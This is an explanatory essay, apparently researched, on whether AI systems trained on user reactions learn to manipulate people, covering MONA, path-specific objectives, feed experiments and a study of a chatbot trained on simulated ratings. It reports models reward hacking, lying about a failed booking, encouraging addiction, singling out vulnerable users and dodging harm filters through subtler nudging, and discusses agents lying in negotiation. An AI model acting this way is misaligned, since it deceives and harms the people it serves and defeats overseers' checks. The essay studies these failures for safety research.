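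The team's answer is to keep steps small enough for overseers to evaluate accurately. The team argues that single actions are easier to judge than long plans and usually do less damage. In the programming experiment, the agent could cheat in one step by writing code that listed the expected answers, but a penalty on long code was enough to remove the incentive. The argument is weaker for conversation, where a natural step is one reply and a very persuasive system might need only one reply to manipulate someone.

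A MONA agent also has an incentive to sway the approver. Under Theorem 3.1, the approval is one of the things the agent gains by controlling, and the paper acknowledges that this could mean making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. This incentive is limited to the current approval, so the agent has no incentive to prepare the rater for future ones.

MONA may also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In theory, assuming perfect optimisation, MONA would find the best possible policy if approval were perfect, and would do at least as well as an expert if approval were based on that expert's prospects after each action. In practice, it will almost always earn less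 measured reward than ordinary RL, and a company that trusts its engagement figures would count that as a loss.

*MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, adds that the method offers no guarantees. Each step toward a harmful outcome might look best to the overseer. An agent might also have acquired its own goals and choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. RL would not have rewarded this choice, but might not have prevented it.

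For these reasons Farquhar and colleagues, who published MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, did not recommend it for that year's systems. They judged that developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious harm, and advised improving monitoring first. That advice depends on monitoring continuing to work as systems improve, and in the paper they wrote that they did not expect this. In a reply below the blog post, the team said its core members had moved on to other work and hoped others would continue the research.

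In a March 2026 preprint, Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the ideal approval in the camera grid with simple statistical models that had learned from examples to predict intended behaviour and hacking. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. It is therefore unclear whether learned approval can be both safe and useful.

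Heath also suggests applying MONA to content recommendation. He argues that the short horizon suits the problem, but that it is hard to build an approval signal that reflects real value to users and not just engagement.

### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

A system trained on a short horizon cannot learn from any later outcomes, including harmless ones. Path-specific objectives allow a long horizon and leave out only the effects that pass through the user's preferences. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call preferences a *delicate* part of the environment, meaning that designers cannot easily say what those preferences should be and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm.

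In the earlier example, moving a user's preferences for sport and politics from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.9) raised the value of a political post from 0.5 to 0.9. An ordinary long-horizon recommender gains that extra 0.4 on each later political post. A path-specific objective instead values later posts by the preferences the user would have had under some default, such as a feed that picks posts at random. If the user would have stayed at (0.5, 0.5), each later political post counts as 0.5, however much the recommender has changed the user. If the user would have drifted to (0.3, 0.7), each one counts as 0.7.

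The default must not depend on what the recommender does, or the incentive comes back. Designers can set the default by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how preferences normally change, or holding preferences fixed. If they hold preferences fixed, they can reset the default to the user's current preferences at each decision, so it does not go out of date the way a model of the user's original preferences would.

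Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the idea in a simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever the system showed them and visited more often after clicking. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the system earn reward by building loyalty. Across 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in preferences, with similar accuracy and almost no effect on how loyalty developed. Each version added less than 15% to training time.

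Preferences still changed considerably, and they changed somewhat even when the recommender picked articles at random. Removing the incentive prevents a system from gaining by changing its users, but it can still change them as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require *stability*, meaning that influence nobody is rewarding must be unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences might meet this requirement, since people already encounter competing influences, but they know of no way to prove it. In their counterexample, the content that best fits a user's current worldview happens to radicalise them.

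Designers need a lot of causal knowledge to use the method. They must decide which variables make up a user's preferences and what affects them, observe those preferences at least partly, and estimate how they would have developed under the default. Experiments alone cannot provide that estimate over several steps. A platform can show some users post A and others post B, but it cannot observe how someone who saw A would later have behaved with the preferences that B would have given them. Designers therefore have to simulate the user or make further assumptions. Such estimates can be very wrong even in a simple simulation. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, the neural network badly underestimated how far a recommender had shifted its users' preferences.

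*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* also objects to the aim itself, arguing that causal analysis cannot distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of its two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A path-specific recommender would gain nothing by helping, because its reward ignores any change in taste it causes. To allow such help, designers have to ask users which changes they would welcome, but a system rewarded for respecting their answers could gain by influencing those answers.

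### Annotators, principles and character

Developers can combine these methods with other ways to weaken the incentive, such as having paid annotators, rather than users, rate a system's replies. Changing users' preferences then has no effect on the reward, which comes from the annotators' ratings. The system still has an incentive to influence the annotators, but developers can select and train them and check their ratings against each other.

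Farquhar and colleagues suggest guiding the approval with a form of constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against a list of written principles, to identify steps that show good reasoning or practical sense. A principle against flattery or false urgency could address influence within a single reply, which a short horizon cannot. The principle would work only as well as the judging model recognises such influence, and a system in training has an incentive to find the cases that the judge misses.

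Developers can also try to give a model a character that refuses to manipulate people even when manipulation would increase its reward. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, path-specific objectives remove the incentive by changing the reward, while myopic training leaves the incentive present but is meant to avoid revealing it. Character training is meant to stop the model from pursuing the incentive even if training reveals it. Farquhar and colleagues mention character mainly as a risk, since a model that has one may pursue reward hacks that its RL training never encouraged. A model that dependably refused to manipulate people would also refuse in the single-step cases that MONA misses, but if it only appeared to have this trait, its character could undo the protection of a short horizon.

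## The case that social media feeds are a poor guide

Some critics question whether social media feeds are useful evidence about manipulation by advanced AI. Some see little sign that real feeds have changed people's preferences to increase engagement. Others point out that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking many actions on its own, could manipulate people for reasons that don't apply to feeds.

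### Whether a feed gains by changing its users

In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff questioned the factual basis of Russell's paragraph in the forum question *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He expected that any gain an algorithm of the time could make by changing people's tastes would be lost in noise and much smaller than the gain from serving the tastes they already had.

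People click, or don't, for many reasons unrelated to the feed, and this noise makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose users click on 30% of posts, and a change in their preferences raises this to 30.1%. A company comparing two groups would need about 3.3 million independent observations in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rate rose to 35%, about 1,400 would be enough. Large platforms have millions of observations and do detect tiny effects. Chen, Beutel and colleagues measured a 0.07% increase in the time people spent watching YouTube (*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, 2018).

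Detecting an effect is harder in training than in an experiment like this, because training has to link a person's later clicks to one of the many recommendations they saw earlier. A 2022 abstract from Google Research, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, similarly describes return visits as hard to optimise because they are sparse and the signal is weak relative to the noise.

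Freitas-Groff later explained why he expected present tastes to dominate. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, had suggested that feeds could change people as partisan news channels seem to. Freitas-Groff replied that news channels probably do this through long exposure. He argued that a feed would have to recommend many videos to have the same effect, and the clicks on those videos would be worth far more than any later change in the viewer's behaviour.

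In a hypothetical example, a feed recommends 20 extreme videos, each with a 30% chance of a click, for an expected 6 clicks. Afterwards the user is one percentage point more likely to click on each of the next 200 recommendations, which adds an expected 2 clicks. Most of the reward therefore comes from clicks on the extreme videos rather than from the change in the user's preferences.

But the feed would also have gotten clicks by recommending something else. If the best alternative videos had a 29% chance of a click, they would have brought in 5.8 clicks, so the extreme videos' direct advantage is only 0.2 clicks. The change in the user adds 2 clicks, ten times that advantage. A system that counted all 200 later recommendations would recommend the extreme videos even if the alternatives had a 39% chance of a click. Freitas-Groff's argument therefore works best when one post is clearly more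 attractive than the rest, or when the horizon is too short to include the later gain. When several posts are about equally attractive, even a small effect on the user could determine which one the system recommends, provided that training can detect the effect.

Another commenter, reallyeli, offered the simpler explanation that feeds show extreme content because it gets clicks immediately. Reallyeli guessed that training would select the same system even if extreme posts had no effect on how predictable users were. Users might still become more extreme, but as a side effect of the feed serving their present tastes.

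SamClarke, also on the thread, doubted that this distinction mattered, because training selects whatever performs best. If changing users improves performance, he argued, it doesn't matter whether the system "intends" to do it. Reallyeli replied that we can still ask, without using the word "intention", whether training selected the system because of its effect on users. The answer matters more for predicting advanced AI than for judging the harm done by feeds, since a person radicalised as a side effect is no better off. But if the effect on users played no part in selecting the system, there is less reason to expect a better planner to look for new ways of changing them.

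Reallyeli also proposed a test in which the algorithm chooses between two posts. The first is more likely to get a click, but the second polarises the people who click on it. A system that chose the second would be giving up immediate reward for the sake of the post's effect on users. This is a practical version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for pursuit, though reallyeli was not sure that suitable posts exist.

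### What experiments on real feeds have found

Russell's factual claim combines three statements that need different evidence:

- Influence: feeds affect what people think or do.
- Persistence: feeds change people's preferences in ways that last.
- Pursuit: feeds change preferences because doing so raised their reward in training.

Researchers can test influence and persistence by experimenting on users. To test pursuit, they also need evidence about why training produced a particular ranking.

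There is good evidence that feeds can influence their users. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up for some people and down for others. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party, and people who saw more felt colder, by about two points on a 100-point scale in each case. Because the researchers chose the rankings, the experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel, but it doesn't show whether X's own ranking was doing so.

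*Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects* (Liu et al., 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, using a site that resembled YouTube and showed real YouTube videos. Some participants received balanced recommendations, while others received recommendations slanted towards one side of a policy issue. Even heavy slanting had little effect on people's policy attitudes. This counts against the idea that a feed can quickly convert people, but the exposure was too short to show what years of use might do.

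The largest experiments on persistence took place around the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to switch randomly chosen users to a chronological feed for three months. The study included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Those who switched spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

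This design has a weakness as a test of persistence, because the study removed the algorithm from people who had already used it, often for years. If the algorithm had changed them permanently, removing it would also have made no difference.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem by testing the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. They recruited active US users of X through the survey company YouGov in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, about 1,200 of whom had used the chronological feed before the study.

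Switching the algorithm on increased those 1,200 people's engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted an overall measure of their political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, about 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the attitudes of people who already used it, which matches the Meta result. Neither change affected people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party.

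The accounts that people followed help explain the asymmetry. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists. X's chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, and the share from conservative accounts there was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would keep seeing these posts. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that experiments in which people left Facebook altogether found some political effects because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm.

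Freitas-Groff might not count this as a change of preference. He distinguishes changing what people want from giving them new information, such as telling them about a channel they turn out to like. Gooen replied that preferences and information are hard to tell apart, for example in disagreements about abortion. If any change in what people choose counts as a preference shift, then following new accounts counts, and the X study is evidence that a feed can cause such a shift.

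The evidence that the change in attitudes lasts is less direct. The final survey came at the end of the seven weeks, when people were still on their assigned feeds. Gauthier and colleagues infer that the change lasts by comparing people who had originally chosen different feeds, and they acknowledge that the two groups may differ in ways they did not measure. The study also covered only one platform in one summer, and Republicans and independents accounted for most of the effect.

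None of these experiments tested whether a feed chose posts in order to change its users' preferences. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A myopic system that ranked posts by predicted likes would choose such posts whatever their effect on users. The results also fit Russell's explanation poorly. If the feed had made people more extreme so that they were easier to predict, liberals would probably have moved left as well as conservatives right, and hostility between the parties would probably have grown. The study found a shift in only one direction and no change in hostility. However, it did not measure how predictable users became, which is central to Russell's argument.

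An earlier audit of Twitter supports the simpler explanation. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues (2025) had about 800 users rate posts from their engagement-ranked feed and from a chronological feed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political posts it chose.

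Engagement ranking therefore favors hostile posts even before they have changed anyone's preferences. The audit also shows that a feed serves people's present tastes only as they appear in their clicks, which can differ from what they say they want.

People who work on recommenders take possible side effects seriously. Facebook (2021) described theoretical work by its researchers in which a recommender amplifies the preferences of users who behave in certain ways. This feedback loop requires only that the system recommend what users already like and that users come to like it more as they see more of it.

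### How far ahead production recommenders look

Two systems from 2018 show that companies have trained recommenders to count later reward and used them on the public, within limits.

The first, at YouTube, used an RL method called REINFORCE, which makes a recommendation more likely when high reward follows it. Chen and colleagues added up the reward from a user's activity over 4 to 10 hours. That is long enough to reward a video for drawing someone into an evening of viewing, but too short to reward it for changing their politics over several months. The system was also only one of many that proposed candidate videos, and a separate model ranked the candidates before users saw them, so the system could not carry out a plan unless that model ranked its candidates highly enough.

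A technical shortcut further limited the system's ability to plan ahead. The team could not freely experiment on users, so it trained the system on records of what earlier recommenders had shown. Learning a long plan from such records requires a correction at every later step, because the new system would have followed up with different recommendations. Multiplying many corrections together makes training unstable, so the team corrected only for the current recommendation. In effect, training credited each video with the viewing that followed it under the old recommenders. That would make it hard to learn a plan that works only if the same system follows through, such as provoking users and then serving their new tastes.

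Chen and colleagues reported that viewing time rose by 0.85% in one live experiment. The gain came from adjusting the training to account for showing several videos at once, and the new and old versions used the same reward. The result therefore does not measure the value of planning ahead.

The second system decided which push notifications Facebook sent to people's phones. Facebook had previously predicted how likely each notification was to lead to a click or a meaningful interaction, and sent those that scored well (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018, *Horizon*). This method missed effects that appeared long after the decision. Its replacement was a deep Q-network, a neural-network form of Q-learning, which chose whether to send or drop each notification. It estimated each action's total future reward, *Q*, and sent the notification when *Q*(send) exceeded *Q*(drop) by a large enough margin.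 The system earned reward for activity on Facebook and incurred a small penalty for each notification, to limit the number sent.

Gauci and colleagues report that the system significantly improved activity and meaningful interactions, but they do not give the size of the gain. They also used several weeks of data to train a similar system to notify people who manage Facebook pages, and it improved daily, weekly and monthly measures. They attribute this to finding the page managers who would stay active if notified. If so, the system improved by selecting better recipients rather than by changing what the managers wanted, but the published results cannot show which explanation is right.

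Horizon also includes a tool that checks whether a problem suits RL. It looks for some feature of the user's situation that the system's actions affect and that in turn predicts reward. Without one, engineers can treat each decision separately and RL has no advantage. The engineers were therefore checking for something close to the structure that worries safety researchers, the chain of arrows that gives a system a control incentive. But the feature need not be a preference, and could instead be how many notifications someone has received that day. Flodorner, a commenter on the forum thread, made the same distinction, arguing that the notification system's incentive depends on whether its inputs are causally connected to preferences. Even so, learning that Facebook had used this kind of RL made Flodorner considerably more concerned.

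RL has since become common in recommenders, but much of it optimises only short-term reward. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) say in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* that recommenders typically optimise immediate feedback such as clicks. They conclude that OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems trained with RL, learn to match an existing ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. A company's use of RL therefore does not by itself show that its feed optimises long-term reward.

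Matveev and colleagues built a music recommender that does look ahead. Each track earns a reward of 1 for a like and up to 0.1 for the share of it that the user hears. Training also counts rewards from the rest of the listening session with a discount factor of 0.9, so a like ten tracks later has a weight of about 0.35. Keeping the corrections for several later steps, which the YouTube team had dropped, increased the estimated reward. The researchers also trained a model of users' responses, so the system can simulate what the user would do next after each possible track and choose the one with the highest predicted total reward. This is planning with a model of a person, although the researchers tested it on recorded data and not on live users.

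Language models have made such simulations more detailed. In 2018, Chen and colleagues considered realistic simulation of recommendation data unviable. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026), Li, Xu and colleagues, a team that includes ByteDance researchers, trained a language model on records from a short-video platform to predict whether a given user would like, share or comment on an item. They then used this model as a simulator to train a smaller model with RL. The smaller model proposes several items for the same user, and the reward for each is the rating from 1 to 5 that the simulator predicts.

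This training is deliberately myopic. Li and colleagues observe that showing a real person an item changes that person's state, which makes it hard to compare items fairly. Their simulation avoids this problem by holding the user's history fixed for every option, so the recommender earns no reward for changing the user. They tested the trained recommender on multiple-choice questions built from public reviews, not on a live feed. *More Than a Score* (2026) also trains a recommender with a simulated user, which gives feedback in words, again based on the user's past preferences.

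The same tools could be used to train recommenders over longer horizons. Li and colleagues' simulator can add each predicted response to the user's history before predicting the next one. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes simulators in which users' interests drift over time. A recommender trained in such a simulator to maximize total engagement over many steps would have an incentive to steer that drift. It might learn to change simulated users in ways that don't work on real ones, so a failure to manipulate real users would not show that the incentive was absent.

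Companies can also favour long-term effects without using RL. Engineers test new versions of a feed on some users and keep those that do best. *PIT* (2026) describes a 24-day test at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, where the main measures were viewing time and retention over seven days. In a seven-day test at Kwai Brazil, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) raised usage time per device by 0.37% and the number of users still active on the seventh day by 0.19%. A version could do best in such a test partly because it had changed its users, even if its training was myopic. But engineers compare only a few versions this way, while RL adjusts a system over millions of examples, so testing is a much weaker search for ways to change people.

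### Why Russell's supporters are not persuaded

Someone who shares Russell's view can accept most of this evidence and still defend the extrapolation. The published systems had short horizons, only partly controlled what users saw, and could only show them other people's posts. Under those conditions the break-even formula predicts little reward for changing users, so someone who accepts the argument would expect only weak evidence that these systems changed them. Simulated recommenders did learn to change users when they had a longer horizon and could increase their reward by doing so.

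The limits on how far ahead real feeds optimize are also mostly practical. Matveev and colleagues list sparse feedback, uncertainty about how to design the reward, infrastructure, and the difficulty of evaluating a system before release. Companies have a commercial reason to overcome these obstacles because they want users to return next week as well as click today. A short horizon offers less protection when engineers can't yet extend it than when developers have chosen it for safety.

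Anyone who defends the argument by saying that it predicts a weak record cannot also cite that record as evidence for it. Russell writes as though feeds had already demonstrated the danger, but the field experiments do not support that. They show that a feed can shift people's views, but not whether any feed has learned to do so because it is rewarded for it. His supporters therefore have to rely on the theory, the simulations and any evidence from systems other than feeds.

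Platform secrecy makes it hard to establish whether recommenders pursue changes in users' preferences. Outside researchers can change what a user sees, but they cannot retrain a platform's recommender with its effect on users removed from the training objective and compare the two versions. Platforms could make that comparison, and they may optimize over longer periods than they have disclosed. The lack of evidence that recommenders pursue such changes is therefore only modest evidence that they don't.

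### Manipulation as a means to a task

Even if researchers settled every question about feeds, their findings might reveal little about AI agents, because an agent can have a different reason to manipulate people.

A feed's reward depends on its users' reactions, so changing the preferences behind those reactions can increase the reward. This is *reward-driven* manipulation. An agent's reward may instead depend on completing a task that a person could help or obstruct. Manipulating that person is then a way to complete the task, and the reward need not depend on the person's preferences at all. This is *task-driven* manipulation.

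A company might use an agent to negotiate prices with suppliers and give it a reward of 1 for each discount. If honest arguments succeed 60% of the time and inventing a cheaper rival offer succeeds 75% of the time, lying raises the agent's expected reward by 0.15. The supplier does not rate the agent and wants the same things after the conversation as before. The agent has changed only what the supplier believes, and the false belief only has to last until the supplier signs.

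Several safeguards designed for feeds would not prevent this. Replacing users' ratings with those of paid annotators makes no difference if the reward is the discount. A short horizon does not help when a single message is enough. A path-specific objective that ignored effects on the customer's preferences would leave the supplier's beliefs unprotected. Extending it to the supplier's beliefs would also remove the reward for honest persuasion, which the company wants from the agent. Developers would need to distinguish legitimate arguments from deceptive ones, and removing all incentive to influence people does not do that.

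In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model slanted its summaries to steer a second copy of itself. The model earned no reward for the copy's preferences or satisfaction. It was influencing a program rather than a person, but it did so to perform its task.

Feeds contain no comparable cases, so relying on them could lead people to underestimate the danger from agents. Finding that a feed leaves its users' preferences alone would not show that a negotiating agent won't lie to suppliers. Agents can also have reason to manipulate people both to finish tasks and to get good ratings, for example if developers reward an assistant for both.

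Feeds could equally lead us to overestimate how often agents will manipulate people. Every reward a feed receives depends on a person's reaction, so influence is always relevant to it. Many agents do work that doesn't depend on anyone's reaction, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests, and they gain nothing by manipulating people. A feed also has thousands of opportunities to influence the same person, while an agent may exchange a few messages with a supplier and never contact them again. How often agents manipulate people depends on the tasks they perform, how people respond and what developers penalise. We can't estimate any of these from feeds, so the evidence has to come from tests of agents and incidents involving them.

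Russell's supporters can reply that the two kinds of manipulation have the same cause. In both, developers reward an outcome without specifying how the system should treat the people who affect that outcome. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of an instrumental goal also covers both. On this view, task-driven manipulation strengthens the argument by showing that the danger extends beyond systems trained on engagement.

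That reply broadens the case for concern but makes feeds less important to it. A general argument about badly specified goals would apply to the negotiating agent even if nobody had ever built a feed. Feeds remain the closer comparison for chatbots trained on their users' reactions, because the chatbot's reward also depends on pleasing the person it can influence.

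## What language models learn when users' reactions are the reward

How far the comparison with feeds applies to a language model depends on what its developers reward. The reward may come from its user, a paid rater, another model or a test its answer must pass.

### What developers reward today

Developers usually adjust a language model with ratings from paid annotators, and some use another model as the judge. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues explain why annotators are harder to exploit than users. A model generally has no information about the annotator, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators on average. But a user who rates a reply has often just told the model about their job, marriage and worries. Annotators who chat with the model are the main exception, since they also reveal things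 about themselves.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several reward signals used to train ChatGPT, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but it does not give the weights.

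Whether training rewards flattery depends on how much weight users' ratings have in the total reward. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering reply scores 0.5 higher than an honest one on users' ratings but 0.3 lower on the other signals. If users' ratings make up 20% of the reward, flattery lowers the total by 0.14. If they make up 40%, flattery raises it by 0.02. OpenAI believes something similar happened in April 2025, when it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a reward signal and had to withdraw a sycophantic model within days.

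OpenAI also considers users' reactions after training. Before launching a new model, it tests the model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. In January 2026 it stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

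A company can keep that promise and still favour models that bring people back. People return to assistants they find useful and to ones they have come to depend on, and a count of return visits does not distinguish between the two. In these statements, OpenAI does not say whether it ever uses return visits as a training reward. If it uses return visits only to choose between finished versions of a model, they exert the same weak pressure as the live tests that platforms run on feeds. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had changed how it uses feedback, but did not describe the change.

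Advertising adds a more feed-like objective to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* repeats the company's principle that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A separate system picks the ads. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes a model called the orchestrator, which checks the conversation for buying intent and writes search queries. The system then retrieves matching ads, filters and scores them, and enters the best in an auction. Most campaigns now pay per click or bid for outcomes, according to OpenAI figures in Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* (2026). OpenAI therefore earns money from users' reactions to ads, but its policy bars that income from shaping the assistant's replies.

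The separation is less clear for Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent that represents the brand and draws on information the brand chooses. AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future* does not report what, if anything, these agents are trained to maximise. An agent rewarded for sales would have the same reason to mislead customers as the negotiating agent in the earlier example.

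### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up ratings

Williams and colleagues tested what a model learns when users' ratings are its only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta, and had it talk to simulated users. In most settings, the same kind of model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up ratings and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

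The researchers then trained the chatbot to write more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas many other methods need two replies to the same prompt. The updated chatbot talked to new users, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

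Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for them. These covered 28 sub-environments in four settings.

| Setting | Sub-environments | Scored chatbot turns | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 12 | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking-assistance | 4 | 2 | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | To lie about the booking or steer the user away from it |
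| Action-advice | 8 | 2 | A good experience after doing something harmful | To play down the harm |
| Political-questions | 4 | 1 | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In therapy-talk, users described problems such as drinking, gambling, theft or violence, and wanted to hear that they could carry on. The trained chatbot told them they could, and sometimes gave practical advice. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction, was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace. The chatbot called this a temporary loan and advised her to manage the inventory so that nobody would notice.

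In the booking-assistance environment, the chatbot's booking tool always returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned instead to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the trip was a good idea, or ask for more details as if it had not yet tried to book.

Users in the action-advice setting were undecided about whether to do something. One wondered whether online bingo was a safe way to relax. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. Those who did go ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users took the harmful action.

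The political setting had liberal, conservative, socialist and alt-right users. The chatbot guessed their views from how they phrased their questions. It was already quite sycophantic before training and became more so.

The original model behaved almost entirely properly, except in some action-advice cases. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training, although KTO could reinforce it only when it arose through random variation in the model's own replies. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern with three models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

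### Which of these are preference shifts

The four settings reward different kinds of influence, most of which don't involve changing users' preferences. In therapy-talk and political-questions, users already want agreement, and the chatbot supplies it. It would earn the same reward if the conversation didn't change them at all. This resembles a feed that shows extreme posts because they get clicks immediately. In booking-assistance, the chatbot gives the user a false belief about the booking, which has to last only until the user gives a rating.

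Action-advice comes closest to Russell's concern, because the chatbot changes what the user chooses to do and the changed user then gives higher ratings. But undecided users may also have liked encouragement when they received it, so training could have favoured encouragement even if it had not changed their choices. Kasirzadeh and Evans's test would separate the two explanations by training a second chatbot with users whose later ratings did not depend on what they had done, and checking whether it gave the same advice.

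Williams and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call the behaviour *feedback gaming*, and think *feedback tampering* is a better term for deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing a person's preferences or values. Their experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn to exploit the people who rate it, but much weaker evidence that a model would learn to change those people's preferences or values.

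### Finding the vulnerable 2%

Most people seeking help with an addiction probably don't want a chatbot to encourage the addiction, so the researchers repeated therapy-talk with a mixture of users. Some were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest were independent and rewarded good advice. The chatbot could read notes describing each user's character before it replied.

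A simple calculation shows why it matters whether the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by *g* with a vulnerable user and lowers it by *l* with anyone else, and that vulnerable users make up a share *p* of the population. A chatbot that has to treat everyone alike gains from harmful replies only if

*p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*).

If *p* is 2%, *g* must be more than 49 times *l*. A chatbot that can recognise vulnerable users gains from harming them however few they are, because it can still give everyone else good advice. A smaller share of vulnerable users only gives it fewer examples to learn from in training.

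Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot encouraged their habits while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The researchers saw little sign of the effect fading as the share of vulnerable users fell. Their way of selecting examples may help explain this. Positive examples came only from the top-rated sixteenth of conversations, so if vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could have supplied about a third of those examples. Real ratings could be similarly skewed if mainly delighted or angry users bother to leave them.

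The researchers also worried that describing users as gullible made the task too easy, so they tried other clues to which half of the users were vulnerable. In one version, the only clue was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that a warning about gullibility may have made the model more careful at first.

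In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the chatbot had to infer what kind of user it was talking to from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. This supports the argument that detailed inference about users strengthens the incentive, since training taught the chatbot to target vulnerable users based only on what they said in the conversation.

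### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm while still using user ratings as the reward. The first was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. In the therapy-talk environment, this did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

The second approach was to have GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

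The filters failed for two reasons. In therapy-talk and political-questions, they removed most of the overtly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned from borderline ones that passed and then produced more harmful ones. In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge often missed the subtler nudging. The researchers had shown the judge the failed booking and told it that hiding an error from the user was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of making them.

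Filtering thus changed the form of the manipulation, as *MONA* warns that penalties could. A user will discover a false booking by the time they reach the hotel, but someone who has decided against the trip may never find out that the chatbot had a reason to discourage it.

The researchers then gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether it praises an argument, poem or piece of mathematics more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes sentences.

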